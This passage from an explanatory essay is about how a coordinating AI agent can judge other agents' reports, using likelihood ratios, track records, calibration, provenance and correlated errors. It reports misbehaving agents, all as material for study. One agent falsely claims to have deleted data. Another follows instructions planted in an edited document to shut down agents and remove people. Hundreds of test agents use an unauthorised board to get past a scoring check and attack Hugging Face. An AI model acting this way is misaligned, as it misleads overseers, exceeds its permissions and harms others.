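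Newer models closed more of the gap between the trusting policy and the one that learned who was lying. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time however often the scout lied, while accuracy for the Sonnet models fell as low as 62%. Anthropic's explanation is that all the models understand in the abstract that sources have their own incentives but don't act on this without prompting. The scores measure only the listener's decisions, so they don't show whether a low-scoring model failed to identify the liar or identified it and kept using its reports.

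The inference is much weaker when honest agents make mistakes. Suppose each scout is equally likely to be the liar, the liar gives a false report half the time, and honest scouts are wrong 10% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, the liar and an honest scout will then contradict each other 50% of the time, and two honest scouts 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). The probability of seeing both contradictions, A with B and A with C, depends on who is lying:

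- If A is the liar: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
- If B is the liar: 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09
- If C is the liar: 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.09
- If D is the liar: 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.03

The four figures add up to 0.46, so the probability that A is the liar is 0.25 / 0.46, or 54%. A third contradiction, between A and D, would raise it to 72%. With only the first two contradictions, the probability would be 86% if honest scouts were wrong 2% of the time, and 37% if they were wrong 20% of the time.

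These figures also assume that one of the scouts is a liar, which a recipient seldom knows. If there were only a 20% chance beforehand that the group included a liar, the two contradictions would leave a 25% chance that A was lying and a 53% chance that nobody was. The recipient would still know that somebody was wrong about the coast road and somebody about the bridge, so it should look for more evidence on both.

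The agents' mistakes may not be independent either. If B and C are copies of one model, they may have made the same kind of mistake, and A would then look like the liar even though its report was accurate. A coordinating agent that drops whichever agent disagrees with the rest could therefore lose the only one that noticed a missing table.

### Comparing it with facts

The content of a statement is more useful to a recipient who knows the facts. *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* (Levine, 2022) distinguishes content from cues, which are features of a message that someone can count or time. The number of details in a report is a cue, while whether each detail makes sense given everything else the recipient knows is a matter of content. Levine advises ignoring cues and judging content in context, an approach he developed in a 2010 paper with J. P. Blair and A. J.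 Shaw.

Suppose an article reports that people were right about lies only 36% of the time. A newcomer to the subject would see a poor result, but Levine would doubt the claim, because he knows that the figure is three standard deviations below the average and that few theories could explain it.

Context also improves lie-detection accuracy in experiments. Social Science Space's *Putting the detective work in lie detection* (2015) reports Levine's summary of several experiments in which useful context raised accuracy to as much as 75%. In a 2001 study he cites, students' accuracy was close to chance on unfamiliar topics but 69% when the interviews were about issues on their own campus.

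People don't automatically make good use of the facts they have. Hartwig (2005, *Interrogating to detect deception and truth*) gave 30 police officers, with an average of nearly 22 years' experience, a case file and let them question mock suspects however they liked. The officers correctly judged whether a suspect was lying 56.7% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

Hartwig's next experiment varied when the interviewer revealed the evidence. Every mock suspect had visited a shop and touched a briefcase, but only the guilty ones had stolen money from it. Witness statements and fingerprints therefore pointed equally to innocent and guilty suspects. Students watched the interviews and judged who was lying. They were right just over 42% of the time when the interviewer revealed the evidence at the start, and just over 60% of the time when the interviewer held it back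 until the end.

The timing matters because guilty suspects who know the evidence can make their story fit it. Guilty suspects who don't know it tend to avoid mentioning the shop or the briefcase, or deny having been near them. Innocent suspects mention both more freely, because they believe they have nothing to hide.

Hartwig and her colleagues turned this into a method called Strategic Use of Evidence. The interviewer plans questions around the evidence, asks for a free account, then asks specific questions, and reveals the evidence only at the end. If a witness saw the suspect's car near the crime, the interviewer asks whether the suspect owns a car, what it looks like, and where the suspect drove that day.

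In an experiment with 82 police trainees, those who had about three hours of training in the method were right 85.4% of the time, compared with 56.1% for the rest. The trained interviewers believed 85% of the innocent suspects and 14% of the guilty ones, a likelihood ratio of 5.9. The untrained interviewers' ratio was 1.3. Each group had only 41 interviewers, so the trained group's true accuracy could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

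Even a ratio of 5.9 is only a third of what the coordinating agent needs before the deletion. The interviewers had to infer guilt from how suspects responded to ambiguous evidence, but the coordinating agent can often inspect what the report describes. For example, it might count the rows in every table of both databases. Suppose the counts match in 98% of cases when the report is true and 4% when it is false. A match then has a likelihood ratio of 24.5 and raises belief from 85% to 99.3%, just above the 99% needed.

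The result applies only to faults that would change the row counts, so the counts would probably not have exposed the missing indexes in the migration that Yang and colleagues described. The coordinating agent should choose facts that would differ if the claim were false, and get them from a source that the coding agent could not have altered. A test log that the coding agent wrote is closer to another statement by the same reporter than to independent evidence.

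### Asking follow-up questions

A recipient can also question the reporter to get more statements to compare. The coordinating agent could look at the new database first, then ask the coding agent to list the tables it moved, the number of rows in each and the command it used to run the tests. If the coordinating agent first mentioned that it had found only nine tables, the coding agent could adjust its account to fit.

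New questions are better than repeated ones. In *Discriminating Between Statements of True and False Intent*, Granhag, Mac Giolla and colleagues asked questions that liars would not expect, but the liars were still about as consistent as the truth-tellers. Masip and colleagues suggest this was partly because the interviewers asked the same questions in all three interviews, so the questions were unexpected only the first time. A new question can also test the same fact in a different way, as when Wu and colleagues asked about a shorter part of the same chain of contacts.

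The coordinating agent should ask neutral questions that give it something to check, such as "Which tables did you move?" A challenge like "Are you sure?" may only reveal how easily the coding agent gives in. Llama 3.3 70B gave in to nearly every challenge, so a retraction from a model like it has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is little evidence that the report was false.

Questioning has a serious limit, because a reporter can be wrong and still answer consistently. A careful liar may have prepared a complete story, or may stay close to the truth and lie only about the missing tables. An agent that made an honest mistake may not contradict itself either. The agent that reported "All clean" after reading only a summary line could read the same line again and give the same answer. A second copy of the model might misread it the same way.

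Suppose true reports survive questioning 95% of the time. Half of the false reports are lies, which survive 50% of the time, and the other half are honest mistakes, which survive 90% of the time. False reports then survive 70% of the time, so surviving has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.4. Although the questions catch half of the lies, surviving them raises the coordinating agent's belief in a report only from 85% to 88%. The answers are more useful if they include file names, commands and row counts that the coordinating agent can look up.

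## Learning from a reporter's track record

The coordinating agent can learn only a limited amount by questioning the coding agent about one report, but it may also have many of the coding agent's earlier reports. If someone has checked those against the facts, the coordinating agent can see how often the coding agent has been right. Turning that record into a probability takes care, because an agent that has been right three times out of three is not certain to be right the fourth time.

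### Counting right and wrong reports

The usual method comes from online trading. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, wanted buyers on sites such as eBay to be able to predict how a stranger would behave in a sale. Applied to reports, their model assumes that each reporter has a fixed but unknown probability of being right. Before there is any evidence, every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Each checked report then makes some values likelier than others, which produces a beta distribution, written Beta(α, β):

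α = correct reports + 1

β = false reports + 1

The average of this distribution is the probability that the next report is correct:

probability = α / (α + β)

A new reporter starts at Beta(1, 1), which gives a probability of 1/2 that its next report is correct. Ten correct reports change the distribution to Beta(11, 1) and raise the probability to 11/12, or 92%, with the tenth adding less than one percentage point. If the eleventh report is false, the distribution becomes Beta(11, 2) and the probability falls about seven points to 11/13, or 85%.

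If the record covers only "pass" reports, the 92% already takes into account that the next report is a "pass", just as a base rate for such reports does.

A recipient that knows something about reporters of this kind should start from that knowledge rather than from 50%. The coordinating agent's starting figure was 85%. It can represent this as Beta(8.5, 1.5), which is equivalent to ten imaginary reports, 8.5 of them correct. Ten correct reports then raise the probability to 92.5%, and a failure after those lowers it to 88%. The surer the agent is of its starting figure, the more imaginary reports it should use.

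Ten correct reports still leave a lot of uncertainty. Under Beta(11, 1), there is a 5% chance that the reporter's true accuracy is below 76%. The deletion needs odds of more than 100 to 1, so a reporter starting from Beta(1, 1) would need 100 correct reports in a row.

*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for high-stakes decisions, which is to use the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. For a perfect record of n reports, its formula simplifies to n / (n + 3.84). Ten correct reports give an estimated reliability of only 72%, and the deletion would need 385 correct reports. The rule for when to act on a report uses the average, so using the lower bound is more cautious. That seems sensible when one estimate will be used for thousands of decisions, because an overestimate would affect all of them.

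### Discounting old reports

A reporter's reliability can change, so old results may deserve less weight. Jøsang and Ismail multiply both counts by a forgetting factor, λ, before adding each new result:

new count = λ × old count + latest result

ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, give the example of five successes followed by a failure. Without discounting, the failure lowers the estimated probability of success from 86% to 75%. With a decay factor of 0.5, it lowers the estimate from 75% to just under 50%, because the five old successes together weigh slightly less than the one recent failure.

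Fast forgetting also limits how much a recipient can trust anyone. The weights of an endless series of reports add up to 1 / (1 − λ), which is 10 when the factor λ is 0.9, so trust in even a perfect reporter can never rise above 11/12. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), which adapts the beta model to negotiating language models, has the same ceiling. A track record alone could justify the deletion only if the factor were about 0.99 or higher. ElSalamouny and colleagues point out that earlier work offered no sound way to choose the factor, since the right value depends on how often the reporter changes.

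In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, the language model only counts events, and ordinary code calculates the score. This seems wise, because a model that judges for itself may respond to a teammate's failure with a needlessly burdensome safeguard, as *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) notes.

Designers also have to decide how inactivity affects a reporter's score. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution* moves a score halfway to 50% every 30 days. After a month of silence, a score of 92% falls to 71%, but a score of 30% rises to 40%, so a bad reporter can improve its score by doing nothing. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) instead shrinks α and β by the same factor. If both halve, Beta(11, 1) becomes Beta(5.5, 0.5) and the probability stays at 92%, but the next failure lowers it to 79% instead of 85%. This is better because silence makes the recipient less sure how reliable the reporter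 is, without showing that its reliability has changed in either direction.

### Separate records for separate tasks

An agent that is reliable about software tests may be unreliable about legal documents. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution* therefore keeps a separate score for each agent in each subject, so an agent with an excellent record in coding starts at 50% in medicine. This stops a reputation in one field from outweighing a specialist in another, but it also discards useful evidence, because an agent that has accurately reported 100 test runs probably deserves a score above 50% when it first reports on a migration.

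Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, offer a compromise in which a past result counts for more if its task resembles the current one. Their score amounts to a sum over past tasks:

score = sum of (result × similarity² × decay)

The result is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Similarity is 0 for unrelated tasks and 1 for tasks of the same kind. Decay reduces the weight of old results. Ignoring decay, a success on a task with a similarity of 0.9 adds 0.81, while a failure on one with a similarity of 0.3 subtracts 0.09.

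Feng and colleagues tested the scores on six sets of questions from outside the training subjects, with three models to choose from. Sending each question to the model with the highest score gave about 60.7% correct answers, compared with 59.1% for a majority vote and 57.5% for always using the best single model. The gains are small, but even choosing the best model for each subtest with hindsight would have given only 60.8%.

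The scores could also adjust when a different model became the reliable one. In the most severe version of that test, they raised the accuracy of a small coordinating model from 46% to 71%. But when half the history favoured the old choice and half favoured the new one, the scores made four of the five coordinating models less accurate.

Different kinds of claim need separate records, just as they need separate starting levels, but each record then contains less evidence. Thirty correct reports give 97% in a single record, but only 92% in each of three records of ten.

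### Competence and honesty

An agent that often fails at its tasks can still report on them accurately. Suppose the coding agent fails at four of ten migrations but reports all ten outcomes correctly. With a Beta(1, 1) prior for both task success and report accuracy, the estimated probability that it completes the next migration is 7/12, or 58%, while the estimated probability that its next report is accurate is 11/12, or 92%. The coordinating agent should perhaps give the migrations to another agent, but it has good reason to believe this one's reports.

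In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026), each agent similarly keeps two separate beta ratings of another agent, one for how well it performs and one for how far to trust what it says about others. Jøsang and Ismail, by contrast, weight an agent's ratings of others by that agent's own reputation, which assumes that good traders also report truthfully.

Even a record of reports alone mixes honest mistakes with lies. The direction of the errors can help tell them apart, because an agent that misreads its logs at random should sometimes report a failure that never happened. If honest errors were equally likely in both directions, the chance that eight false reports would all overstate success would be 1 in 256. But honest errors often go mostly in one direction. The agent that read only a code checker's summary line would report "All clean" every time, so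 its errors would all overstate success. A one-sided record is therefore a good reason to doubt an agent's claims of success, but it doesn't prove that the agent is lying.

### How a record can mislead

Only checked reports are evidence of reliability. Suppose a reporter is wrong in 20 of 100 reports, and the recipient checks ten and finds two false. The beta estimate from those ten is 9/12, or 75%. If the recipient also counts the 90 unchecked reports as correct because nobody complained, the estimate becomes 99/102, or 97%. A recipient that checks only suspicious reports will probably underestimate the reporter's reliability, so at least some checks should be random. Feng and colleagues found that their method became more accurate as they increased the share of answers with known results from 5% to 100%.

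Agreement with other agents is a poor substitute for checking an agent's reports. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (Gou and Liu, 2026) updates each agent's trust score partly by how much it agrees with the majority. Under such a rule, an agent can lose trust when it is the only one that is right.

Gou and Liu also warn that agents with good early results may attract all the later requests. An agent that is right 90% of the time has a 10% chance of getting its first report wrong, which would put its estimated accuracy at 33%. A recipient that always consults the highest-rated agent may then never find out that the first result was bad luck. They suggest occasionally consulting lower-rated agents.

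Easy tasks can inflate a record. Fifty correct reports on changes to a website's text would give the coding agent an estimate of 98%, although they are weak evidence about its reports on migrations. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback from more valuable transactions. If each small job counts as a tenth of a report, the fifty add up to five, and the estimate is 86%. Such weights also make it harder for a reporter to build a good record on small jobs and exploit it later.

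An agent's track record can also stop applying to it, because the developer may replace the model and keep the agent's name. Jøsang and Ismail worried about the reverse problem, in which sellers change their names to escape a bad reputation. A new prompt can also change how the agent describes its work, and a new testing tool that cuts off long output can hide failures from it. The recipient may not learn of such changes. *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (Chu, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) reports one experiment on a commercial service that provided no fixed identifier for the exact model it was running.

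A company can reduce this problem by storing the versions of the model, prompt and tools with every checked report. When one of them changes, the company can start a new record and count the old one as a small number of imaginary reports. This handles change better than discounting reports by date, because an unaltered model does not become less reliable with age. Identical copies can also share a record if they do similar work, whereas people would each need their own. Ten copies with ten correct reports each provide a hundred results, enough for an estimate of 99%.

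### Whether language models use a track record

A recipient can ignore a good record even when it has been shown one. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. Each model saw how two other agents had answered five earlier questions and how they answered a new one. One agent was always right and the other always wrong. In half the tests, the agents also gave their reasoning on the new question. The researchers trained the models by rewarding correct final answers.

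They then changed the agents' behaviour in two ways. In the swapped-identity test, the agent with the perfect record gave the wrong answer and the other gave the right one. In the all-wrong test, both gave wrong answers.

| Model and subject | What the agents gave | Normal | Identities swapped | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | Answers only | 73.0% | 62.2% | 5.4% |
| Qwen, mathematics | Answers and reasoning | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |
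| Llama, mathematics | Answers only | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.5% |
| Llama, mathematics | Answers and reasoning | 86.5% | 83.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen, programming | Answers only | 75.7% | 67.6% | 12.2% |
| Qwen, programming | Answers and reasoning | 86.5% | 89.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama, programming | Answers only | 59.5% | 51.4% | 5.4% |
| Llama, programming | Answers and reasoning | 83.8% | 85.1% | 20.3% |

After the swap, accuracy fell by at most 11 percentage points and sometimes rose. A model that relied on the record would have followed the wrong agent, and its accuracy would have fallen sharply. The models mostly ignored the history and judged the current answers.

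When both agents were wrong, Qwen's accuracy on mathematics fell from 73.0% to 5.4%. The same model scored 64.9% when the researchers trained it to work alone, so it could probably have solved many of the questions it got wrong. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to blind conformity, but the training may explain much of it. Until the final test, one of the two answers had always been right, so the model could succeed by choosing between them.

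To fix this, they split the task into two stages. In the first, the model sees only the history and summarizes how reliable each agent has been. In the second, it sees that summary, the new question and the agents' answers, but not the history. A persuasive new answer therefore can't influence the summary.

Even without training, the two stages raised the models' accuracy on the programming questions by 7 to 26 percentage points. Training added more when it also rewarded the model for naming the reliable agent in the first stage. With answers only, Qwen's accuracy on mathematics was 73.0% after ordinary one-stage training, 75.7% after two-stage training that rewarded only the final answer, and 81.1% after two-stage training with the additional reward. Adding the same reward to one-stage training lowered accuracy to 62.2%, because the model learned to guess the reliable agent from the current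 answers.

Zhou and colleagues then gave larger, untrained models a harder test with four other agents, three of which argued persuasively for wrong answers. On 90 general-knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.4% when shown only the current answers and 97.8% with the two-stage method. On 40 graduate-level science questions, the method raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 90% to 100%. The gains were smaller and less consistent when the three unreliable agents were weaker models attempting to answer correctly. Gemini 3 Flash's score on the science questions fell from 92.5% to 85.0%, a difference of only three answers.

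In the researchers' published example, the history doesn't mark which past answers were right, so the models had to work that out themselves. The larger models they tested still named the reliable agent at least 85% of the time, but two smaller ones managed only 40% to 53% on the science questions, where guessing would give 25%. A coordinating agent that can't tell whether an old migration was complete would learn little from such a history, so it needs a record that includes the results of checks.

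Relying on a record can also mislead an agent if the reporters' identities are swapped. With the two-stage method, such a swap cut Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on general knowledge from 96.7% to 46.7%. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell only from 85.6% to 81.1%, perhaps because it checked the answers more thoroughly itself. In every experiment the same agent was the most reliable throughout the history, so the results don't show how well the method would adapt if the agents' reliability changed gradually.

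The researchers tried a partial defence: they had the model answer the question on its own first, then gave it that answer in the second stage. When all four agents were wrong on the science questions, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 35% to 55%, still far below the 90% it scored alone. Similarly, the coordinating agent could inspect the new database before opening the coding agent's report.

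Knowing whom to consult may not be enough to improve the final answer. Chu and colleagues gave six copies of a model one passage each, but only two of the passages helped to answer the question. The copies could read one another's answers, and a program used the correct answers to learn which copies were worth consulting. After 40 questions, some groups kept what the program had learned for the next 40, and others started afresh. In the Qwen3-32B groups that kept it, the share of choices that went to another copy with a useful passage was 4.9 percentage points higher. Their final score was 1.3 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Groups of Gemma-4-31B also made better choices without a detectable gain in accuracy.

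One reason may be that the Qwen agents switched to the answer they read only about a quarter of the time when it differed from their own. A further experiment moved the useful passages to different copies, so the old record pointed to the wrong ones. Groups that kept the record then scored 1.5 points lower than groups that started afresh. When the passages weren't moved, groups that kept the record scored 0.1 points lower. The difference between these two effects could be due to chance.

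### Correcting a reporter's stated confidence

Some reporters attach a confidence to each claim, such as "I am 90% sure that the migration is complete." The recipient can check these numbers against the reporter's track record by grouping past reports by stated confidence and calculating what fraction of each group was correct.

| Stated confidence | Reports | Correct | Share correct | Corrected confidence |
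|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 65% |
| 80% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 65% |
| 90% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 80% |
| 99% | 20 | 17 | 85% | 85% |

In the raw shares, the agent was right more often when it was 70% sure than when it was 80% sure, probably by chance, since each group has only 20 reports. Isotonic regression removes such reversals by fitting the data as closely as possible with values that never fall as stated confidence rises. Here it merges the two groups and gives both a value of 65%, because 26 of their 40 reports were correct. From then on, the coordinating agent should treat "99% sure" as 85%, which is no higher than its starting figure and far too low for the deletion.

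*Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (Sharma, Sharma and Sharma, 2026) uses this method to learn a separate correction for each agent in each subject. The larger GPT-OSS 20B was consistently overconfident, while the smaller Llama 3 8B tended to be underconfident or unstable, so one correction would not suit both. But a language model judged which answers were correct, so any mistakes it made would carry over into the corrections.

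In tests on medical, financial and factual questions, the corrected confidence on its own reduced harmful actions only marginally. Combining it with other checks, such as whether citations were valid and information was up to date, cut harmful actions to between 10% and 13% of their original number. Using checks from one subject on questions from another raised the rate of harm by 25% to 35%.

Isotonic regression can correct a reporter's stated confidence, but it can't make the reporter better at telling its good work from its bad. If the coding agent writes "99% sure" on every report, the correction replaces each 99% with the agent's overall accuracy. The regression can also be overconfident when it has few reports to learn from. If the agent has claimed 99% only five times and was right each time, the regression gives 100%. The beta model gives 6/7, or 86%, which is safer to use until the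 coordinating agent has checked more of those reports.

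## Tracing where a report came from

The coding agent's track record shows how far to trust claims it makes from its own evidence. If it only passed on a test result from a testing subagent, the subagent's record matters too. If three agents report the same result, the coordinating agent needs to determine whether they found it separately or copied it from one another. In both cases, it needs the claim's provenance, which is a record of who first made the claim, what evidence they had, and which agents passed it on.

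### What to record with a claim

The coordinating agent could store the claim "all tests pass" with four other facts.

| Field | Entry for the migration | What the recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The coding agent | Ask questions, and check for impersonation |
| First source | A testing subagent | Look up the right track record, and notice repeats |
| How the source knew | It ran the tests at 14:05 on the latest version of the code and read the full output | See how much of the claim the evidence covers |
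| Checks since then | None | Avoid treating an unchecked claim as settled |

A report can mislead if it leaves out how the source knew. Shapira and colleagues describe a researcher asking an agent named Ash to delete an email containing a made-up password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped the email setup on its own machine instead and claimed to have deleted the secret. Its owner then found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website. If Ash had reported that it had wiped the local setup and not looked at the mailbox, it would have been obvious that the email might still exist.

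Ash made a similar mistake after removing researchers' names from its memory files. It assured one researcher that the record was gone, although the names were still in the conversation it was working from. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make these agents fail, so the cases show what can go wrong but not how often.

A claim can also become weaker evidence each time an agent passes it on. Suppose the testing subagent reports a pass 95% of the time when the tests pass and 10% of the time when they don't, a likelihood ratio of 9.5. The coding agent relays the result accurately 90% of the time and otherwise reports a pass whatever the result. The probability of a relayed "pass" is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 = 0.955 if the tests pass and 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 = 0.19 if they don't, so the ratio falls to 5.0. A second relay of the same quality would lower it to 3.5. The coordinating agent can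 recover the original ratio of 9.5 by reading the subagent's message directly.

The sender of a report can be very different from its first source. In another of Shapira and colleagues' cases, a researcher posed as Ash's owner, invented an emergency involving a dangerous person, and told Ash to spread the news. Ash emailed everyone on its mailing list, and within minutes several recipients wrote to ask about it. A recipient who checked Ash's track record would have learned nothing about the impostor who made the claim.

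An agent that saves only a link to a source can be misled if someone later edits the source. One researcher persuaded an AI agent named Ash to help write a set of rules for its chat server and to save a link to them in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added instructions to it. Following them, Ash tried to shut down other agents and removed people from the server. An agent can protect itself against such edits by storing a copy of the text it accepted, or a hash, which is a short code calculated from the text. If anyone edits the text, its hash will no longer match the stored one.

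### How claims outlive their sources

People often remember a fact but not where they learned it. In 1993, Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay reviewed the research on source monitoring, the process of identifying where a memory came from. They argued that people infer the source from features such as how vivid the memory is and what they recall of the time and place, because memories do not carry a label naming their source. People can therefore mistake something they imagined for something they saw, or a rumour for news.

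A claim from a distrusted source can become more persuasive as people forget who made it. In 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles that they attributed to either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. The trustworthy sources changed more opinions at first, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared, partly because students had come to agree more with the articles from untrustworthy sources. In a later experiment by Herbert Kelman and Hovland, the difference returned when people were reminded of the source. Other researchers have found that distrusted claims become more persuasive over time only under certain conditions.

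An agent can store a claim's source as text and read it back exactly, which gives it an advantage over people. It loses this advantage if it shortens its notes and keeps only the claim. An agent can also mistake its own messages for someone else's. In Shapira and colleagues' study, an agent called Flux read its earlier posts and concluded that a second copy of itself had written them. It realized its mistake after about six minutes, but an agent confused in this way could take its own claim as confirmation from a colleague.

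Agents also passed on claims without their sources in a much larger incident in July 2026. Agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises began communicating through an unauthorised message board, and many of them later attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. The investigators work for METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks.

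The agents did much of this because they mistakenly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They had a way to produce the right answers without doing the exercises as instructed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that some agents had read a paper and code describing the public version of the test, which does make that check, while OpenAI's own version did not. The agents had read these sources correctly but wrongly assumed that the sources described the test they were taking.

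One message on the board began "PAPER SAYS" and warned only that the answers "MAY FAIL", so it kept both the source and the doubt. But when the agent that had started the board handed its work to a newcomer, it described the scorer simply as "STRICT_CAUSAL", the agents' term for one that checks the method. The newcomer then organised hundreds of agents, mostly to get past a check that did not exist. If the handover had included a note such as "inferred from the public version, not confirmed for ours", the newcomer would have had a reason to question whether the check existed.

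The newcomer also decided not to inspect some source code because its predecessor had confirmed that someone already had. This saved work, and the code may well have held nothing useful. But a recipient that knows only that someone inspected the code can't tell what the inspector looked for.

Other mistaken claims on the board did not last as long. One agent predicted a regular pattern in the restarts of the agents' computers, but others quickly rejected the idea when the next restart did not come on time. Agents could watch for restarts themselves, but the scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its work and shut down. An agent should therefore take most care to record the source of claims that later recipients cannot test.

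Wijk and colleagues had a similar problem because they used AI agents to analyse about 1,300 long transcripts and could check only part of the results. Some of their accounts of individual agents may therefore contain errors. The central point about the scorer is more reliable because OpenAI knows how it scored the test. Both reports call the agents' belief mistaken, but Wijk and colleagues probably learned this from OpenAI, so the two reports should count as one source.

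### Counting one source several times

Suppose the coordinating agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the company's billing program still uses the old database. Three agents then report that it does, and each report is four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The initial odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If the agents each examined the billing program separately, the three likelihood ratios multiply:

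0.25 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16

Odds of 16 to 1 give a probability of 94%. If only one agent examined the program and the other two repeated that agent's report, the coordinating agent should count the evidence once, which gives odds of 0.25 × 4 = 1 and a probability of 50%.

| What the three reports rest on | Separate sources | Odds | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| One examination, repeated by two agents | 1 | 1 | 50% |
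| Two examinations, one of them repeated | 2 | 4 | 80% |
| Three examinations | 3 | 16 | 94% |

The difference can change what the agent does. Suppose updating the billing program now would waste three hours if the claim is false and save one hour if it is true. Updating is worthwhile only if the probability that the claim is true exceeds 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. The agent should start the update if at least two of the reports are independent, and otherwise check the billing program first.

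To avoid double counting, the coordinating agent can group reports by original source and count each source's evidence once. A repeated report still adds evidence if the agent that repeated it checked it for mistakes first, so the coordinating agent should record that check separately. The coordinating agent also needs proof that different names belong to different agents, because a dishonest reporter can create fake identities.

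In 2003, the economists Peter DeMarzo, Dimitri Vayanos and Jeffrey Zwiebel called people's failure to account for repetition in the information they hear "persuasion bias". In their model, people in a network repeatedly average their opinions with those of the people they listen to, as if every round brought new information, and the best-connected people end up with more influence than their evidence justifies.

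The same thing could happen to a team of agents. Suppose the coordinating agent estimates that a job will take 20 hours, and three other agents each estimate 10. All four estimates are equally reliable, so the best combined figure is their average, 12.5 hours. The coordinating agent hears from everyone, but the others hear only from it.

In the first round, the coordinating agent averages all four estimates and gets 12.5 hours. Each of the others averages its own 10 with the coordinating agent's 20 and gets 15. In the second round, the coordinating agent averages its 12.5 with three reports of 15 and moves to 14.4, because its original estimate has come back to it through the others. The team eventually settles on 14 hours, which gives the coordinating agent's first estimate a weight of 40% instead of 25%.

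Agents can't correct for repetition if they see only how many others agree. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) placed 48 small language models in a network and asked them whether medical statements were correct. In each of ten rounds, an agent saw how many of its neighbours agreed, disagreed or were unsure, together with labels such as "chemist", but not why they held those views. In one version, every agent had the same model, label and initial message, so they all started with the same belief. An agent with six neighbours would then see six votes that came from a single judgment. The agents had no information that would let them avoid counting that judgment six times, though the experiment didn't measure whether they did so.

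An agent can also mistake its own influence for independent support. In the July incident, the agent that started the message board apparently thought many others had discovered messaging at the same time. According to Wijk and colleagues, it did not fully realise that its own messages had inspired them.

Two agents can confirm a claim to each other without adding any evidence. In another of Shapira and colleagues' cases, a researcher posing as the owner of two agents, Doug and Mira, emailed them that an impostor had taken over the owner's email and chat accounts. Both agents rightly rejected the message as a trick. But they confirmed their view by messaging the owner's chat account, where they received a reply from someone claiming to still be their creator. An impostor who controlled the account would have said the same, so the reply had a likelihood ratio of about 1. One agent then called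 the other's agreement "good redundancy", although both were relying on the same account. They could have tested the claim by contacting the owner through a channel an impostor could not control.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

Agents can make the same mistake without communicating. Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same time and asked them to build a game. Eighteen of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch, a separate line of work on the shared code. In another experiment, each agent in a group had to create something impressive. More than half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

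Anthropic's explanation is that agents differ only in their model, their context and the software around them, so agents that share all three act alike. If one such agent makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too. Choosing a name is not a factual error, so the 18 of 30 figure does not measure how often copies make the same false report. Anthropic also expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because their histories will differ.

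Different models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares wrong answers across collections of up to 349 models. In a smaller collection, where each multiple-choice question had three wrong options, two closely related Llama models picked the same wrong option 97% of the time when both were wrong. If they had picked wrong options at random, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same developer agreed on more of their errors, and so did more accurate models. A designer who picks the two most accurate models to check each other may therefore get less independent evidence than expected.

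Shared mistakes make agreement less informative. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, and each question has three wrong options. The table shows how often they are right when they agree.

| How their mistakes are related | Both right | Both choose the same wrong option | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, with wrong options chosen at random | 64% | 1.3% | 98% |
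| Unrelated, but when both are wrong they choose the same option 87% of the time | 64% | 3.5% | 95% |
| As above, and the second is wrong on half the questions the first gets wrong | 70% | 8.7% | 89% |

The 87% comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) and is the average rate at which models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. The vote also counted weak and strong models equally, but this probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall. If 15 models were each right only 75% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. A recipient that has the models' track records can do better by following the best model than by counting votes.

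The same problem arises if the coordinating agent asks a second copy of the coding agent to read the test log. After the first report, the coordinating agent is 92% sure that the tests pass. If the second copy's mistakes were unrelated to the first's, another "pass" would have a likelihood ratio of 4.9 and raise its belief to 98%. But suppose that when the first copy wrongly reports a pass, the second does too 80% of the time. The ratio is then only 0.98 / 0.80, or about 1.2, and the coordinating agent's belief rises to 93%.

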